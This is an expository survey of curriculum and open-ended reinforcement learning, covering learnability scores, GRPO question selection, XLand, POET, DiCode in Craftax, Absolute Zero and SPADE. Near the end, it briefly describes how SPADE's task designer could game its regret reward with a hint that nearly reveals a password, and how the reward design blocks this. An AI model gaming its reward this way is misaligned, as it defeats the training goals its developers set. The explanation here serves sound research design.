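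Selecting levels by 1 − p matched SFL in JaxNav when impossible levels were removed in advance, but did poorly when they were included. This suggests that the theory of regret is sound and the proxies for it are flawed. In another test, a selector treated all levels with success rates strictly between 0 and 1 as equally good. It did worse than SFL but beat PLR and ACCEL in JaxNav, and beat PLR in XLand-Minigrid. Much of the benefit therefore comes from leaving out levels that the agent always or never solves, and the exact shape of the curve matters less. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) has since adopted the learnability score to choose its levels.

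### Groups of attempts in language-model training

Reinforcement learning for language models has the same problem in a particularly simple form. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model answer each question several times and gives each answer a reward r of 1 or 0. It then calculates an *advantage* for each answer:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

where r̄ is the average reward in the group and s is its standard deviation. The advantage takes the place of G − b in the policy-gradient update, so the model learns nothing from a question if all its answers are right or all are wrong. With eight attempts, the chance of at least one success and one failure is

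1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

This is 0.992 at p = 0.5 but 0.337 at p = 0.05, so about two thirds of the groups for such a hard question are wasted.

Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability*, prove a more general link between p(1 − p) and learning. For a small training step, the expected improvement is proportional to the squared length of the gradient. Assuming certain quantities are uncorrelated, this squared length is at most p(1 − p) times a factor that depends on the model. One step on a question with a low p(1 − p) therefore can't improve the model much, but a high p(1 − p) doesn't guarantee a large improvement.

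GRPO's division by s weakens this link. According to *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026), the total size of the advantages in a group of G answers is 2G√(p(1 − p)). One success in eight therefore produces an update 66% as large as four in eight does, compared with 44% without the division.

Foster and colleagues' method, LILO, draws four times as many questions as it needs, has the model try each one eight times, and trains on those with the highest p(1 − p). They tested it on two small models (1 and 1.5 billion weights), using three training algorithms and three collections of mathematics questions. In the five combinations they report, final test accuracy rose by 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points (from 19.1% to 21.8% on competition problems, for instance). LILO reached the ordinary method's best accuracy in 30% to 67% of the training steps. It reduced training time by less, because each step includes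 more attempts. On the competition problems, LILO needed 40% of the steps but about half the time, by their timings.

Foster and colleagues also found limits to what selecting questions can do. On a set of grade-school questions, the model approached 95% accuracy in training, and LILO had to search a pool twice as large to find questions that were still useful. Test accuracy stayed below 60%, so choosing better questions did not close the gap between training and test performance. When they applied LILO to a model that had already undergone heavy reinforcement learning, they found plenty of questions with high scores, but training on them hardly improved the model.

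A selector could save attempts by predicting the success rate from the question itself. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) notes that a predicted rate near 50% may be misleading. Suppose a predictor can't distinguish questions the model always answers correctly from questions it always gets wrong. It will predict about 50% for both, although neither can produce a mixed group. Goldilocks therefore trains its selector to predict how much the rewards within a group will vary.

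### When the pool of tasks can grow

Faro, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Learning*, combine the group of attempts with ideas from PLR and ACCEL. Their questions come from a program with adjustable settings, such as the number of dice in a probability problem and the number of faces on each. One combination of settings is a level, and it can produce any number of questions. If the model answers a question correctly s times in n attempts, its estimated regret is

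1 − s/n if s ≥ 1, and 0 if s = 0

One success in eight attempts scores 0.875, four successes score 0.5, and none or all eight score zero. A single success proves that the question is solvable, so the method needs no separate antagonist. For n = 8, the expected score peaks at a success rate of about 26%, so the rule favours harder questions than p(1 − p) does. The program averages the scores for each level, trains mostly on levels with high averages, and creates new levels by changing one setting at a time or by drawing at random.

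On the dice problems, a model with 4 billion weights reached 71.8% accuracy after 500 training steps, while the best competing method reached 33.3%. Most of the difference came from the new levels:

| Method on the dice problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fixed levels, chosen evenly | 31.9% |
| Fixed levels, chosen by regret | 31.2% |
| Chosen by regret, plus random new levels | 33.5% |
| Chosen evenly, plus small changes | 47.1% |
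| Chosen by regret, plus small changes | 62.5% |
| Full method | 71.8% |

Choosing levels by regret made no difference while the levels stayed fixed, because the model soon exhausted them. It helped a lot once regret also determined which levels the program would modify. The gains were smaller over 200 steps. For example, on a puzzle where the model combines numbers to reach a target, accuracy was 50.9%, compared with 44.7% for the next-best method.

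The best difficulty for training is still unsettled. Rutherford and colleagues varied the success rate at which their score peaks and got the best results in JaxNav with the peak at 60%. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) reports that language models did better when training moved from medium to moderately harder questions than when it stayed at medium. Moving to still harder questions made the results worse in all three runs.

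### Regret that training can't reduce

Choosing tasks by regret can fail even when regret is computed exactly. Beukman and colleagues describe two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent, one with the goal on the left and the other with it on the right. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for choosing the wrong side. The agent can do no better than guess, so its average reward is 0 and its regret is 1 in both mazes. In ordinary mazes the reward is at most 0.9, so regret can't exceed 0.9. A designer that maximises regret will therefore keep choosing the T-mazes, and the agent may never learn to solve an ordinary maze. Its policy still satisfies minimax regret, because no policy can reduce the worst-case regret below 1.

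Beukman and colleagues address this by playing the game in rounds. Once the first round reaches equilibrium, the agent must keep its behaviour in every situation that can arise in the tasks chosen so far, and the designer must choose from the remaining tasks. The researchers prove that each round lowers the worst-case regret on the remaining tasks or leaves it unchanged, without increasing it on the earlier tasks.

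They tested an approximate version, ReMiDi, on a game with 64 levers, one of them correct. In some tasks the agent could see which lever was correct, and in others it had to guess, for ten times the reward. PLR with exact regret trained almost entirely on the guessing tasks, and its agents did badly even when they could see the answer. ReMiDi's agents guessed as well as PLR's and always chose the correct lever when they could see it.

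The method needs to know which situations can arise in which tasks, and few real environments provide this information. Beukman and colleagues built their tests to contain irreducible regret, and they acknowledge that it has not been a major problem in earlier benchmarks. They say this is partly because the usual proxies for regret are too inaccurate to pick out tasks with irreducible regret, so better estimates could make the problem more common.

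### Better estimates of regret

*TRACED* (2025) improves the regret estimate by adding a term to PVL for errors in predicting how the environment will change. It proves that the right weight on this term gives a tighter bound on the difference from true regret. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues replaced PVL altogether in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (January 2026). They argue that PVL rewards episodes that go better than expected, whereas episodes on a difficult level usually go worse than expected.

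The Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA) score estimates regret from opportunities the agent missed. Suppose the value network estimates a return of 0.4 at the start of a maze and 0.8 once the agent has picked up a key, but the agent then runs out of moves and gets nothing. Ignoring discounting, the estimated regret is 0.8, the estimate after picking up the key minus the final return of 0. MNA averages such differences over many points in the episode.

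Mead and colleagues compared the scores in mazes with a key and a locked door. In most random layouts, the agent can walk around the door, so the few levels that require the key are easy to miss. PLR did very poorly with PVL or MaxMC and much better with MNA. SFL also did poorly, which they attribute to its looking only at whether an episode succeeded. An MNA-trained designer that built each maze while the agent explored it did even better than PLR with MNA, but training took about four times as long.

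If the value network overestimates returns, MNA can give an impossible maze a high score. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved. PVL and MaxMC also tend to give such levels low scores, and p(1 − p) and Faro's estimate give them a score of zero. Like learning progress, none of these scores can show which of the thirty games the agent has never won are solvable. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* trains a separate classifier to predict which tasks are feasible.

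### Luck, partial success and usefulness

The learnability score also gives the T-mazes its maximum of 0.25, because an agent that guesses wins half the time. Foster and colleagues raise the same objection, using a question about the result of a coin toss as their example. Unlike learning progress, the score can't distinguish luck from partial skill, no matter how many attempts are used to estimate p.

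Many tasks have no clear line between success and failure. An agent that collects between 40 and 60 coins in every episode has no obvious success rate p. Foster and colleagues and Rutherford and colleagues both suggest using the variance of the reward, which equals p(1 − p) when the reward is 0 or 1, but neither group tested this. The variance also depends on the units. Awarding ten points per coin instead of one would multiply it by 100 without changing what the agent could learn from the game.

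Like recent learning progress, the score is calculated separately for each task, so the task of picking up a key gets no credit for the locked-door games that depend on it. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) partly addresses this for language models by considering a problem's type as well as its difficulty. Foster and colleagues note that their score doesn't measure whether a question is worth learning, for example because it resembles those in the final test.

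## XLand, a complete open-ended training system

Besides a rule for choosing tasks, an open-ended system needs a large supply of tasks, an agent that can learn from them and a way to tell whether the agent is improving. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes a system DeepMind built with all of these parts. DeepMind trained agents in XLand, a 3D simulation in which a program can put together an enormous number of games. The goal was an agent that could play games it had never seen, without further training.

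### Worlds, goals and co-players

A task in XLand consists of a world, a goal for each player and the policies of the other players, or *co-players*. The world is the layout at the start of an episode. It includes floors at several heights, ramps between them, and cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. Each player has one of two gadgets. One freezes an object for five seconds, and the other makes an object or player vanish for three seconds and then reappear where it started. A world of nine by nine tiles can have any of more than 10¹⁶ floor plans.

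Stooke and colleagues write the goals in a small logical language. It has four relations (near, on, see and hold), which combine with players, objects and floors to give 212 basic statements. A goal lists one or more options, and an option holds when all of its statements are true at once. For example:

[hold(me, purple sphere) AND near(me, yellow sphere)]
OR [near(me, yellow sphere) AND see(me, opponent) AND NOT hold(opponent, yellow sphere)]

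The agent can satisfy this goal by carrying the purple sphere to the yellow one, or by standing near the yellow sphere while looking at an opponent that isn't holding that sphere. It gets a reward of 1 at every step when at least one of these options is met. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes in real time, so the return can't exceed 900. With three options of three statements each, the language can express more than 10¹⁸ goals.

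A *game* consists of all the players' goals. In hide and seek, the seeker's goal is see(me, opponent) and the hider's is NOT see(opponent, me). Each player receives only its own goal.

Co-players change the task even when the world and the goals stay the same. Suppose the agent and its co-player each get a reward for holding either the purple or the yellow sphere. If the co-player takes the purple sphere and walks off, the agent should go for the yellow one. If the co-player uses its gadget on the agent whenever they meet, the agent should stay out of sight or use its own gadget first.

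To get worlds that were hard to navigate, Stooke and colleagues trained a separate agent to find a single object while a program made random changes to the worlds. The program kept a changed world if this agent succeeded in at least one of 100 episodes but in fewer than half. ACCEL later built its mazes through small edits in a similar way.

### Three nested loops

The training system has three nested loops. Over seconds, reinforcement learning updates the weights of a single agent. Over hours, the system changes which tasks each agent practises and replaces weaker agents with copies of stronger ones. Over days, it trains a new generation of agents that start by learning from the best agent of the previous generation.

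The innermost loop uses V-MPO, a learning algorithm similar to policy gradients. The policy network receives a small image from the agent's viewpoint, information about any object the agent is holding, and the goal. It doesn't receive the reward, so the agent has to recognise from what it sees whether it has reached its goal.

The network also estimates the return the agent would get by pursuing each option alone. An agent can always ignore the other options, so the best return for the full goal can't be lower than the best return for any single option. Stooke and colleagues built this rule into the network, which switches to one option if its estimate is higher than the one for the full goal. In one test, an agent was carrying a black pyramid towards an orange floor when a yellow sphere came into view. The estimate for another option, putting the pyramid near the sphere, rose sharply, and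 the agent did that instead.

### The task filter

Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard for any particular agent. Before training on a task, the agent therefore plays ten episodes of it, and so does a control player that picks its actions at random. If R is the agent's return and R_c is the control player's, the task must meet three conditions, shown here with example settings from Stooke and colleagues:

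1. The agent hasn't solved it: Pr[R > 450] < 0.1
2. It isn't hopeless: Pr[R > R_c + 2] > 0.9
3. It isn't trivial: average R_c < 5

With ten episodes, the first two conditions require that the agent never scores above 450 and that it beats the control player by more than 2 in every one. The third removes tasks that bring reward without any skill, for instance because the agent starts next to the sphere it has to find.

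These settings are strict. A task fails the second condition if the agent scores 300 in half of its episodes and zero in the rest, although it would get the highest possible learnability score if 300 counted as success. Training began with much looser settings. The filter rejected a task as solved only if the agent scored above 375 in all ten episodes, and the agent had to beat the control player only once.

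Stooke and colleagues used the random player as the control player, but they mention that an earlier version of the agent could serve instead. The filter would then show whether the agent had recently improved or worsened at the task, as a selector based on learning progress does.

### Comparing agents across many tasks

The best filter settings for a beginner may be wrong for an expert, so the system adjusts them by letting agents compete, which requires deciding which of two agents is better. Average return would be a poor measure, because one task may allow a return of 800 and another only 20. An agent's worst score across tasks doesn't help either, because some XLand tasks are impossible and every agent gets zero on them.

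Stooke and colleagues divide an agent's score on each goal by the best score any known agent or mixture of agents achieves on it. They then compute the 0th to 50th percentiles of these *normalised scores*. The 0th percentile is the agent's worst score, the 10th is the level it reaches on about 90% of goals, and the 50th is its median. One agent counts as better than another only if it is no worse at any of these 51 percentiles and better at one or more.

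Here is an example with two agents and five goals:

| Goal | Best known score | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 400 (0.5) | 720 (0.9) |
| 2 | 400 | 120 (0.3) | 0 (0) |
| 3 | 100 | 40 (0.4) | 70 (0.7) |
| 4 | 500 | 300 (0.6) | 400 (0.8) |
| 5 | 200 | 120 (0.6) | 40 (0.2) |

With five goals, the three lowest normalised scores are percentiles 0, 25 and 50:

| Percentile | Agent A | Agent B |
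|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 25 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Agent A is ahead at the lowest percentile and agent B at the median, so neither counts as better. Ranking by average return would put B first, by 246 to 196, even though B fails the second goal completely. An agent with 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7 at these percentiles would count as better than both.

The percentiles stop at 50 to penalise specialists. An agent that plays 40% of the games perfectly and gets nothing in the rest scores zero at all 51 percentiles.

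This measure doesn't account for which goals the scores come from, so it can miss forgetting. If agent A dropped from 0.6 to 0.3 on goal 4 and rose from 0.3 to 0.6 on goal 2, its percentiles would stay the same. PowerPlay would detect the drop because it tests every old task.

The best known scores also change during training. If a new agent scores 600 on goal 4, agent A's 300 counts as 0.5 instead of 0.6, even though A hasn't changed. Strong new agents also join the co-players, which makes the tasks harder. So an agent can't reach a permanent maximum on this measure. But its scores from different generations aren't comparable, so Stooke and colleagues report their results on a separate test set where the co-players and the best known scores stay fixed.

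### Populations and generations

The middle loop uses *population based training*. Several agents train side by side, each with its own filter settings. Every 100 million steps, the system looks for an agent that scores at least as well as another at the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles, with a total at least 1% higher. It replaces the weaker agent with a copy of the stronger one, including its weights, filter settings and current training tasks. Each setting then has a 50% chance of a small random change, so the 0.9 in the second condition might become 0.8. In this way, settings that produce broadly capable agents spread through the population. Agents A and B from the example would both stay in the population, because neither is at least as good as the other at all three percentiles.

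In the outer loop, the researchers pick the best agent and start a new population with fresh weights. For the first 4 billion steps, the new agents learn both from reward and through *distillation*, which trains them to match the previous best agent's action probabilities. They copy that agent only at steps where they aren't in a rewarding state, so they mainly learn how it reaches the goal. Earlier research had found that a fresh network trained this way can learn faster and end up better than the one it copies. The previous best agent also becomes a co-player, which gives each generation more varied opponents than the last.

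### Self reward-play

Because each generation trains separately, the researchers can change the reward between generations. In the first two, they replaced the ordinary reward r_t with *self reward-play*:

|r_t − r_{t−1}|

This reward scheme gives the agent a reward of 1 whenever its goal starts or stops being satisfied. An agent whose goal is to be near the purple sphere gets a reward for approaching it, another for moving away, and so on.

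Stooke and colleagues introduced self reward-play because the ordinary reward discourages exploration. An agent that can't see its reward may already be in a rewarding state, so moving things around could change its reward from 1 to 0. Self reward-play rewards the agent for changes in either direction.

Rewarding absolute changes in competence is flawed because it encourages an agent to forget and relearn. Self reward-play uses the same effect on purpose, since an agent that keeps undoing its goal gets a lot of practice at reaching it, but the agent doesn't learn to stay there. Suppose it reaches the goal at step 100. If it stays until the end, it receives a total of 801 under the ordinary reward but only 1 under self reward-play. If it leaves or returns every ten steps, it receives about 400 under the ordinary reward and 81 under self reward-play. The agents therefore trained with the ordinary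 reward from the third generation on.

### Results by generation

The test set combines 1,678 pairs of worlds and games with seven different co-players, which makes 11,746 tasks. Stooke and colleagues kept these worlds and games out of training, along with any game that differed from a test game only in its colours. Their simplest measure is *participation*, the share of tasks in which the agent gets any reward.

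| Generation | Participation | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 23% | 79% |
| 5 | 95% | 82% | 112% |

After two generations of self reward-play, the agents could reach most goals but often scored poorly. Later generations improved most at the 10th percentile, on the tasks where the agents had been weak. The best known scores on the test set come from a fixed group of older agents, several of which had trained on simpler versions of XLand, so a median above 100% doesn't mean the agents were close to perfect.

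The agents never scored on a few per cent of the test tasks. Nearly all of these require a co-player to hold an object or stand on a particular floor, which the agent can't force it to do. In one other task, a physics bug put the object out of reach. Stooke and colleagues conclude that the agent participates in every test task that a person could solve, but participation is a low bar, because a single rewarded step out of 900 counts.

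According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million tasks, which covered about 700,000 games and 4,000 worlds. That works out at about 65 episodes per task. An agent ran at about 50,000 steps per second on eight of Google's AI chips, so 200 billion steps would take about 46 days.

The filter also produced an unplanned curriculum. From the third generation on, the training tasks had stronger co-players, more direct competition and fewer options. The agents also had to change more things in the world before they got any reward.

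### Training without some of the parts

Stooke and colleagues removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Agents trained from scratch with both the task filter and self reward-play reached 84% participation after 16 billion steps. Participation fell significantly when either part was removed. The agents learned nothing useful when both were removed along with a related change to the discounting.

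For later training, they measured the 10th percentile after 20 billion steps. Replacing population-based training with eight separate agents with different fixed settings lowered the best agent's score by about 20%. Replacing the network that compares options with a simpler one lowered it by about another 30%. Removing the task filter had the largest effect, lowering the score by about 65%.

"Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents" tested the outer loop by letting the fourth generation continue training while the fifth began. The fifth generation overtook the fourth with the same amount of training. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from copying into a fresh network, because the fifth generation also had the best fourth-generation agent as a co-player. The published curves show the spread among agents within a population, not how much the results would vary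 if the whole process were repeated.

### Hand-written tasks and fine-tuning

Random combinations of statements rarely produce games that people would recognise, so Stooke and colleagues also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including capture the flag, king of the hill and a version of rock-paper-scissors with coloured spheres. The final agent's average return was 585, or 65% of the maximum of 900.

Some of these tasks could not have occurred in training. In one, the agent had to reach a purple pyramid on an upper floor with no ramp. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, froze the slab with its gadget and walked up. In another, it had to put a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple cube but not near each other. It rearranged the cubes for about 50 seconds until it found a layout that worked, then stopped. DeepMind notes that such behaviour often looks accidental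 but occurs consistently.

The agent never scored in six of the 42 tasks. Three required it to lead or herd another player to a particular place. The other three involved an object that it couldn't reach directly, in one case across a wide gap. In gap tasks like this one, agents fell in and couldn't get out. Every training world allowed them to leave any place they could enter, so they had never had a reason to avoid a drop.

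Stooke and colleagues then trained the agent for another 100 million steps, about 30 minutes, on each of several hand-written tasks. This raised its average return from 39% to 77% of the maximum, while an agent trained from scratch for the same time reached 9% and usually got no reward. These tasks were evidently harder than the full set of 42, on which the agent already averaged 65%. In one of them, the easier of two tasks that require leading a co-player to a coloured floor, the agent had never scored before but learned to do so consistently. Since that task was solvable, the claim that the agent participates in every task a person could solve holds only for the automatically generated test set.

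### How general the agents are

All of this took place in one simulator. In *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022) argue that a simulator with adjustable settings can contain a vast number of tasks but offers experience only within the domain its designers chose to simulate. This criticism applies to XLand, since none of its settings will teach an agent to read a map or use a website. They argue that a system also needs an outer process that keeps looking for new sources of data beyond its current simulator.

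People also designed the goal language, which limits what the agents can learn to do. A goal depends only on the present state of the world, so it can't require the agent to touch the cube before the sphere. The network is built around this language too. It is designed to compare a goal's options, which makes the agent's ability to switch between them less surprising. During training, it also learns to predict which of the goal's statements are true, using correct answers from the simulator that a robot in a kitchen wouldn't have.

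The test tasks come from the same generator as the training tasks and use the same objects, relations and controls. Agents never played hide and seek in training, but they did play games where they had to keep another player in sight while that player pursued another goal. The results are therefore good evidence that an agent can handle new combinations of familiar elements, but much weaker evidence that it can handle new elements. DeepMind claims only that the agents are starting to be "generally capable within this task space". It calls the learning process potentially open-ended, limited only by what XLand can express and by the agent's network, though five generations are too few to show how far away those limits are.

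Later projects kept different parts of the design. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) trained the AdA agent with distillation and an extended task filter, but without population based training. *XLand-MiniGrid* (2023) moved the rules and goals to a much faster grid world, which *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still used. In *SIMA 2* (2025), DeepMind replaced the fixed goal language with a Gemini model that generates tasks and provides the rewards.

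## Generating new environments during training

A rule for choosing tasks helps only if at least one of the available tasks can teach the agent something. Suppose the agent now always wins seventy of the hundred games and has still never won the other thirty. Learning progress and the learnability score are both zero for every game, so the selector has no basis for choosing among them. Easier versions of the thirty might help the agent start learning, but someone has to make them. XLand makes new games by recombining parts within a goal language that people designed in advance. Other systems change the environments themselves while the agent trains, and the most recent ones do this by writing code.

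### POET and its stepping stones

POET, the 2019 algorithm that invents obstacle courses, keeps a population of courses, each with its own agent, a simulated two-legged walker. It starts with a trivial course and an untrained walker. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced POET*, describe a loop with four parts:

1. POET makes random changes to courses whose walkers already do well, for example by raising a stump or widening a gap.
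2. It discards new courses that are too easy or too hard for the existing walkers. From the rest it keeps those that differ most from earlier courses, including old ones that it has retired to an archive.
3. It trains each walker on its own course.
4. From time to time it tries the walkers on each other's courses. If a visitor beats the resident, either immediately or after one training step, a copy of the visitor takes over.

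The fourth part lets agents use a skill from one course to solve another. For example, a walker that keeps one leg raised wastes energy on flat ground and ranks last there, but the same gait carries it over high stumps. Wang and colleagues report that such transfers were essential for solving the harder courses in the original experiments, and that Enhanced POET solved many courses that could not be solved by other means. A course can therefore prepare an agent for a harder one without appearing to, which makes it difficult for a person to plan the sequence of courses.

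The original POET measured how much two courses differed using features that its designers had picked, such as roughness and stump height. Enhanced POET instead compares how the courses rank the walkers. It runs every current and archived walker on a course, and limits very low and very high scores so that differences among clear failures or clear successes don't count. It then converts the ranks to numbers between −0.5 and 0.5. With five walkers these are 0.5, 0.25, 0, −0.25 and −0.5. If the raised-leg walker moves from last to first and the other four drop one place each, the distance between the two courses is

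√(1² + 4 × 0.25²) ≈ 1.12

Two courses that rank the agents in the same order have a distance of zero, however different they look. A course's novelty is its average distance to its five nearest neighbours. The calculation doesn't use stumps or gaps, so it would work for mazes too. Wang and colleagues also replaced the short list of terrain settings with a small neural network that generates the ground, because POET would otherwise have run out of new courses.

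POET produces a population of specialists rather than one agent that keeps improving. Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco (2026) point out in *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs* that POET has no clear way to reuse the specialists' knowledge on unseen tasks and needs a great deal of computing power.

### Interesting tasks, written as code

Neither POET's novelty measure nor learning progress measures whether a skill is worth having. OMNI, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented in 2024, combines learning progress with a language model that is used to look for tasks a person would find interesting, given what the agent can already do. The model was trained on a great deal of text about what people consider worthwhile, so it can favor a game that introduces the first locked door over one that only adds a fifth crate to push.

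OMNI-EPIC, by Maxence Faldor and colleagues, extended the idea from choosing tasks to making them. A language model writes each environment as a program, and a model that doesn't change during training judges whether the result is interesting enough to keep. A program can define any environment that a computer can simulate, so the method isn't limited to varying a fixed list of settings, such as the walls and exits of a maze. It does require a simulator that accepts such programs, as Pantè and colleagues note.

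### Levels suited to the current agent

OMNI-EPIC looks for environments that are individually interesting. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, from February 2026, uses generated code to prepare an agent for one large game. The paper tests its method, DiCode, in Craftax, which Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) built because the usual games for research on open-ended learning were either too slow, like Minecraft, or too simple. The player gathers resources, makes tools and armour, and descends through increasingly dangerous floors. Each of 67 achievements brings a reward the first time the player unlocks it in an episode.

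DiCode keeps an archive of levels and adds to it as follows:

1. The program picks a parent level that the agent solves at least half the time. Any offspring the parent already has must be levels that the agent solves less than a quarter of the time. Among the candidates, a high learnability score makes selection more likely.
2. A language model reads a description of the parent, along with the agent's success rates there and in the full game, and describes a new level.
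3. The model turns the description into Python code.
4. The agent plays the level briefly. The program discards code that crashes and doesn't try to repair it.

The rule for choosing parent levels returns the model to levels where its last change was too large. The code it writes can change the layout, the monsters, the player's starting equipment and even the rules for damage, and sets a goal made up of Craftax achievements. One early level included workstations and extra resources so that the agent could practise making iron armour. When the agent did well, the model wrote an offspring level without this help and with a longer goal. The agent spends 20% of its training steps in the ordinary game and the rest in new and archived levels.

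At first, agents could ignore a level's goal, because Craftax also gives easy rewards for things like eating and collecting wood. This gave the generator misleading feedback, since a level whose goal the agent ignores has the same low success rate as one that is too hard. DiCode now gives a bonus for reaching the goal, normally twice the agent's recent average return in the full game. An agent that averages 20 there gets a bonus of 40 for completing a level.

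All the methods in the comparison used a network with a transformer for memory and trained it with PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. After 2 billion steps, DiCode's agents averaged a return of 48.55 over eight runs in 1,024 unseen worlds, 17% more than the best baseline's 41.59. They made iron armour in 47% of episodes, compared with at most 15% for the baselines, and reached the second floor in 32%, compared with 9%. They defeated a gnome warrior in 15% of episodes, while no baseline ever defeated one.

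The best baseline had no curriculum at all. The others were prioritised level replay, Sampling for Learnability and random selection, and these could only choose the random seed that determines a world's layout. They could not hand the agent a pickaxe or weaken a monster. Removing parts of DiCode shows how much this freedom matters:

| Version | Mean return |
|---|---|
| Full DiCode | 48.55 |
| Random choice of parent | 46.44 |
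| Smaller language model (80 billion weights instead of 235 billion) | 45.88 |
| Smallest language model (30 billion) | 44.38 |
| Model sets goals but can't change the world | 42.82 |
| Model sees neither the parent nor the agent's results | 41.12 |

A language model that has information about Craftax but not about the agent writes levels that are no better for training than ordinary play. Choosing parents at random lowers return by only about two points, but it reduces the success rate against gnome warriors to 0.6%.

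### Ten times the experience

Seven months later, *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax* (Cornelisse, 2026) described a policy with a return of 162, or 71% of the maximum, compared with 48.55, or about 21%, for DiCode. Cornelisse trained the policy from scratch with PPO for 20 billion steps, using a 14-million-weight network with an LSTM, an older kind of memory. The policy makes armour, learns to cast fireballs and fights its way down to the sixth level of the dungeon.

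The two results aren't directly comparable. Cornelisse used ten times as many steps and a different network, and her figure describes one trained policy, whereas DiCode's is an average over eight. Counting steps also favours DiCode, because it leaves out the computation used by a language model with 235 billion weights. A fair test would use the same network and number of steps for both methods, and would also compare their total computation.

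Even so, Cornelisse's result weakens the claim in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* that the late combat tasks are effectively intractable for standard methods. A standard algorithm has now gone four floors deeper, so the baselines' 0% shows only what they can do in 2 billion steps. DiCode may still get agents there sooner. Whether it would also take them further is unknown, because their training stopped at 2 billion steps.

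Craftax is also unusually easy to learn from experience alone. Cornelisse ran an untrained network for 1,000 episodes, and it unlocked 14 of the 67 achievements at least once. It placed a stone in about 1% of episodes and entered the dungeon in 0.4%. Learning these makes further achievements reachable, so the game's own rewards act as a curriculum. The grid game gives its only point after one particular sequence of twenty moves, so it has no intermediate rewards to learn from. An agent could attempt the sequence a billion times in twenty billion steps, and random play would still have only about a 0.1% chance of finding it. If a generator added a version that rewards the first five moves, the agent would need about a thousand attempts to get its first point. Generated levels should therefore help most in games where rewards are rare, so Craftax is a poor place to measure that benefit.

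Her result also shows how easily researchers can mistake a slow or badly configured learner for an exhausted environment. Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues found another case in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*. An earlier PPO agent had stopped improving after 5 billion steps, but when they ran many more copies of the environment in parallel, the agent kept improving long after that point.

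### One model that sets problems and solves them

DiCode uses one model to write levels and trains a different one to play them. When the learner is a language model, it can do both. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a single model as a *proposer*, which makes up coding tasks, and as a *solver*, which attempts them. Each task consists of a program, an input and the program's output for that input. The solver is given two of these and has to work out the third.

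A program that reverses a word and removes its vowels turns "planet" into "tnlp". In a *deduction* task, the solver gets the program and "planet" and has to predict "tnlp". In an *abduction* task, it gets the program and "tnlp" and has to find an input that works. Both "planet" and "plnt" work, so the system checks the answer by running the program on it instead of comparing it with the original input. In an *induction* task, the solver gets a short description and half of a set of input-output pairs, and has to write a program that also works on the hidden half.

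The solver gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The proposer earns the most from tasks that the solver only occasionally gets right, because its reward follows the rule that Faro and colleagues later used to estimate regret. Training in both roles updates the same weights.

Training began from a single program that returns its input unchanged. For a 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 already specialised for code, average accuracy rose from 56.6% to 61.6% on coding benchmarks and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics, although this training included no mathematics problems. Its overall average of 50.4 was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model trained on problems written by people. Larger models gained more, with increases of 5.7 points for 3 billion weights, 10.2 for 7 billion and 13.2 for 14 billion.

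The "zero data" label applies only to the reinforcement learning, since Qwen had already learned from a vast amount of human text and code. Its large gain in mathematics may come partly from reasoning it had already learned, which practice with code made more reliable. Some of the models trained on human mathematics problems still scored higher in mathematics, with the best averaging 45.8%.

### SPADE

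Absolute Zero's tasks are single questions. In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the model writes whole environments, in which the solver acts, sees the result and acts again. Each environment is a Python program with one function that starts an episode and another that takes an action and returns the new observation and reward. In some runs the environments are games. In others they are simulated software tools with a database behind them, and the solver has to carry out several instructions from a user.

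The designer also writes a hint for each environment. It may explain the main idea but must not give away the answer. The solver plays 16 times with the hint and at least 16 times without it, and the difference in average return serves as an estimate of regret:

regret = (average return with hint) − (average return without hint)

PAIRED used a second learner to estimate what return was achievable. Here the solver with a hint takes that role, and the regret is the difference between the solver's average returns with and without the hint. The regret is near zero if the solver has already mastered the environment or if the environment is impossible, because the hint doesn't help in either case. In one game about an audio signal, the hint raised the average return from 0.30 to 0.65, so the regret was 0.35.

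A designer could exploit the reward for regret by pairing a game that asks for an arbitrary password with a hint that nearly reveals it. Regret would be high, but the solver would learn nothing useful. However, regret makes up only 40% of the designer's reward. The other 60% depends on the solver's win rate without the hint. The designer earns that portion in full when the win rate is between 40% and 60%, and less outside that range, so a password game would lose most of its reward.

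Liu and colleagues compared SPADE's games with RLVE, a set of 400 environments written by people, whose difficulty adapts to the model. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, coding and logic puzzles:

| Model size (weights) | Before training | RLVE | SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 38.9 | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| 8 billion | 49.8 | 53.8 | 55.5 |
| 30 billion | 50.2 | 53.0 | 58.3 |

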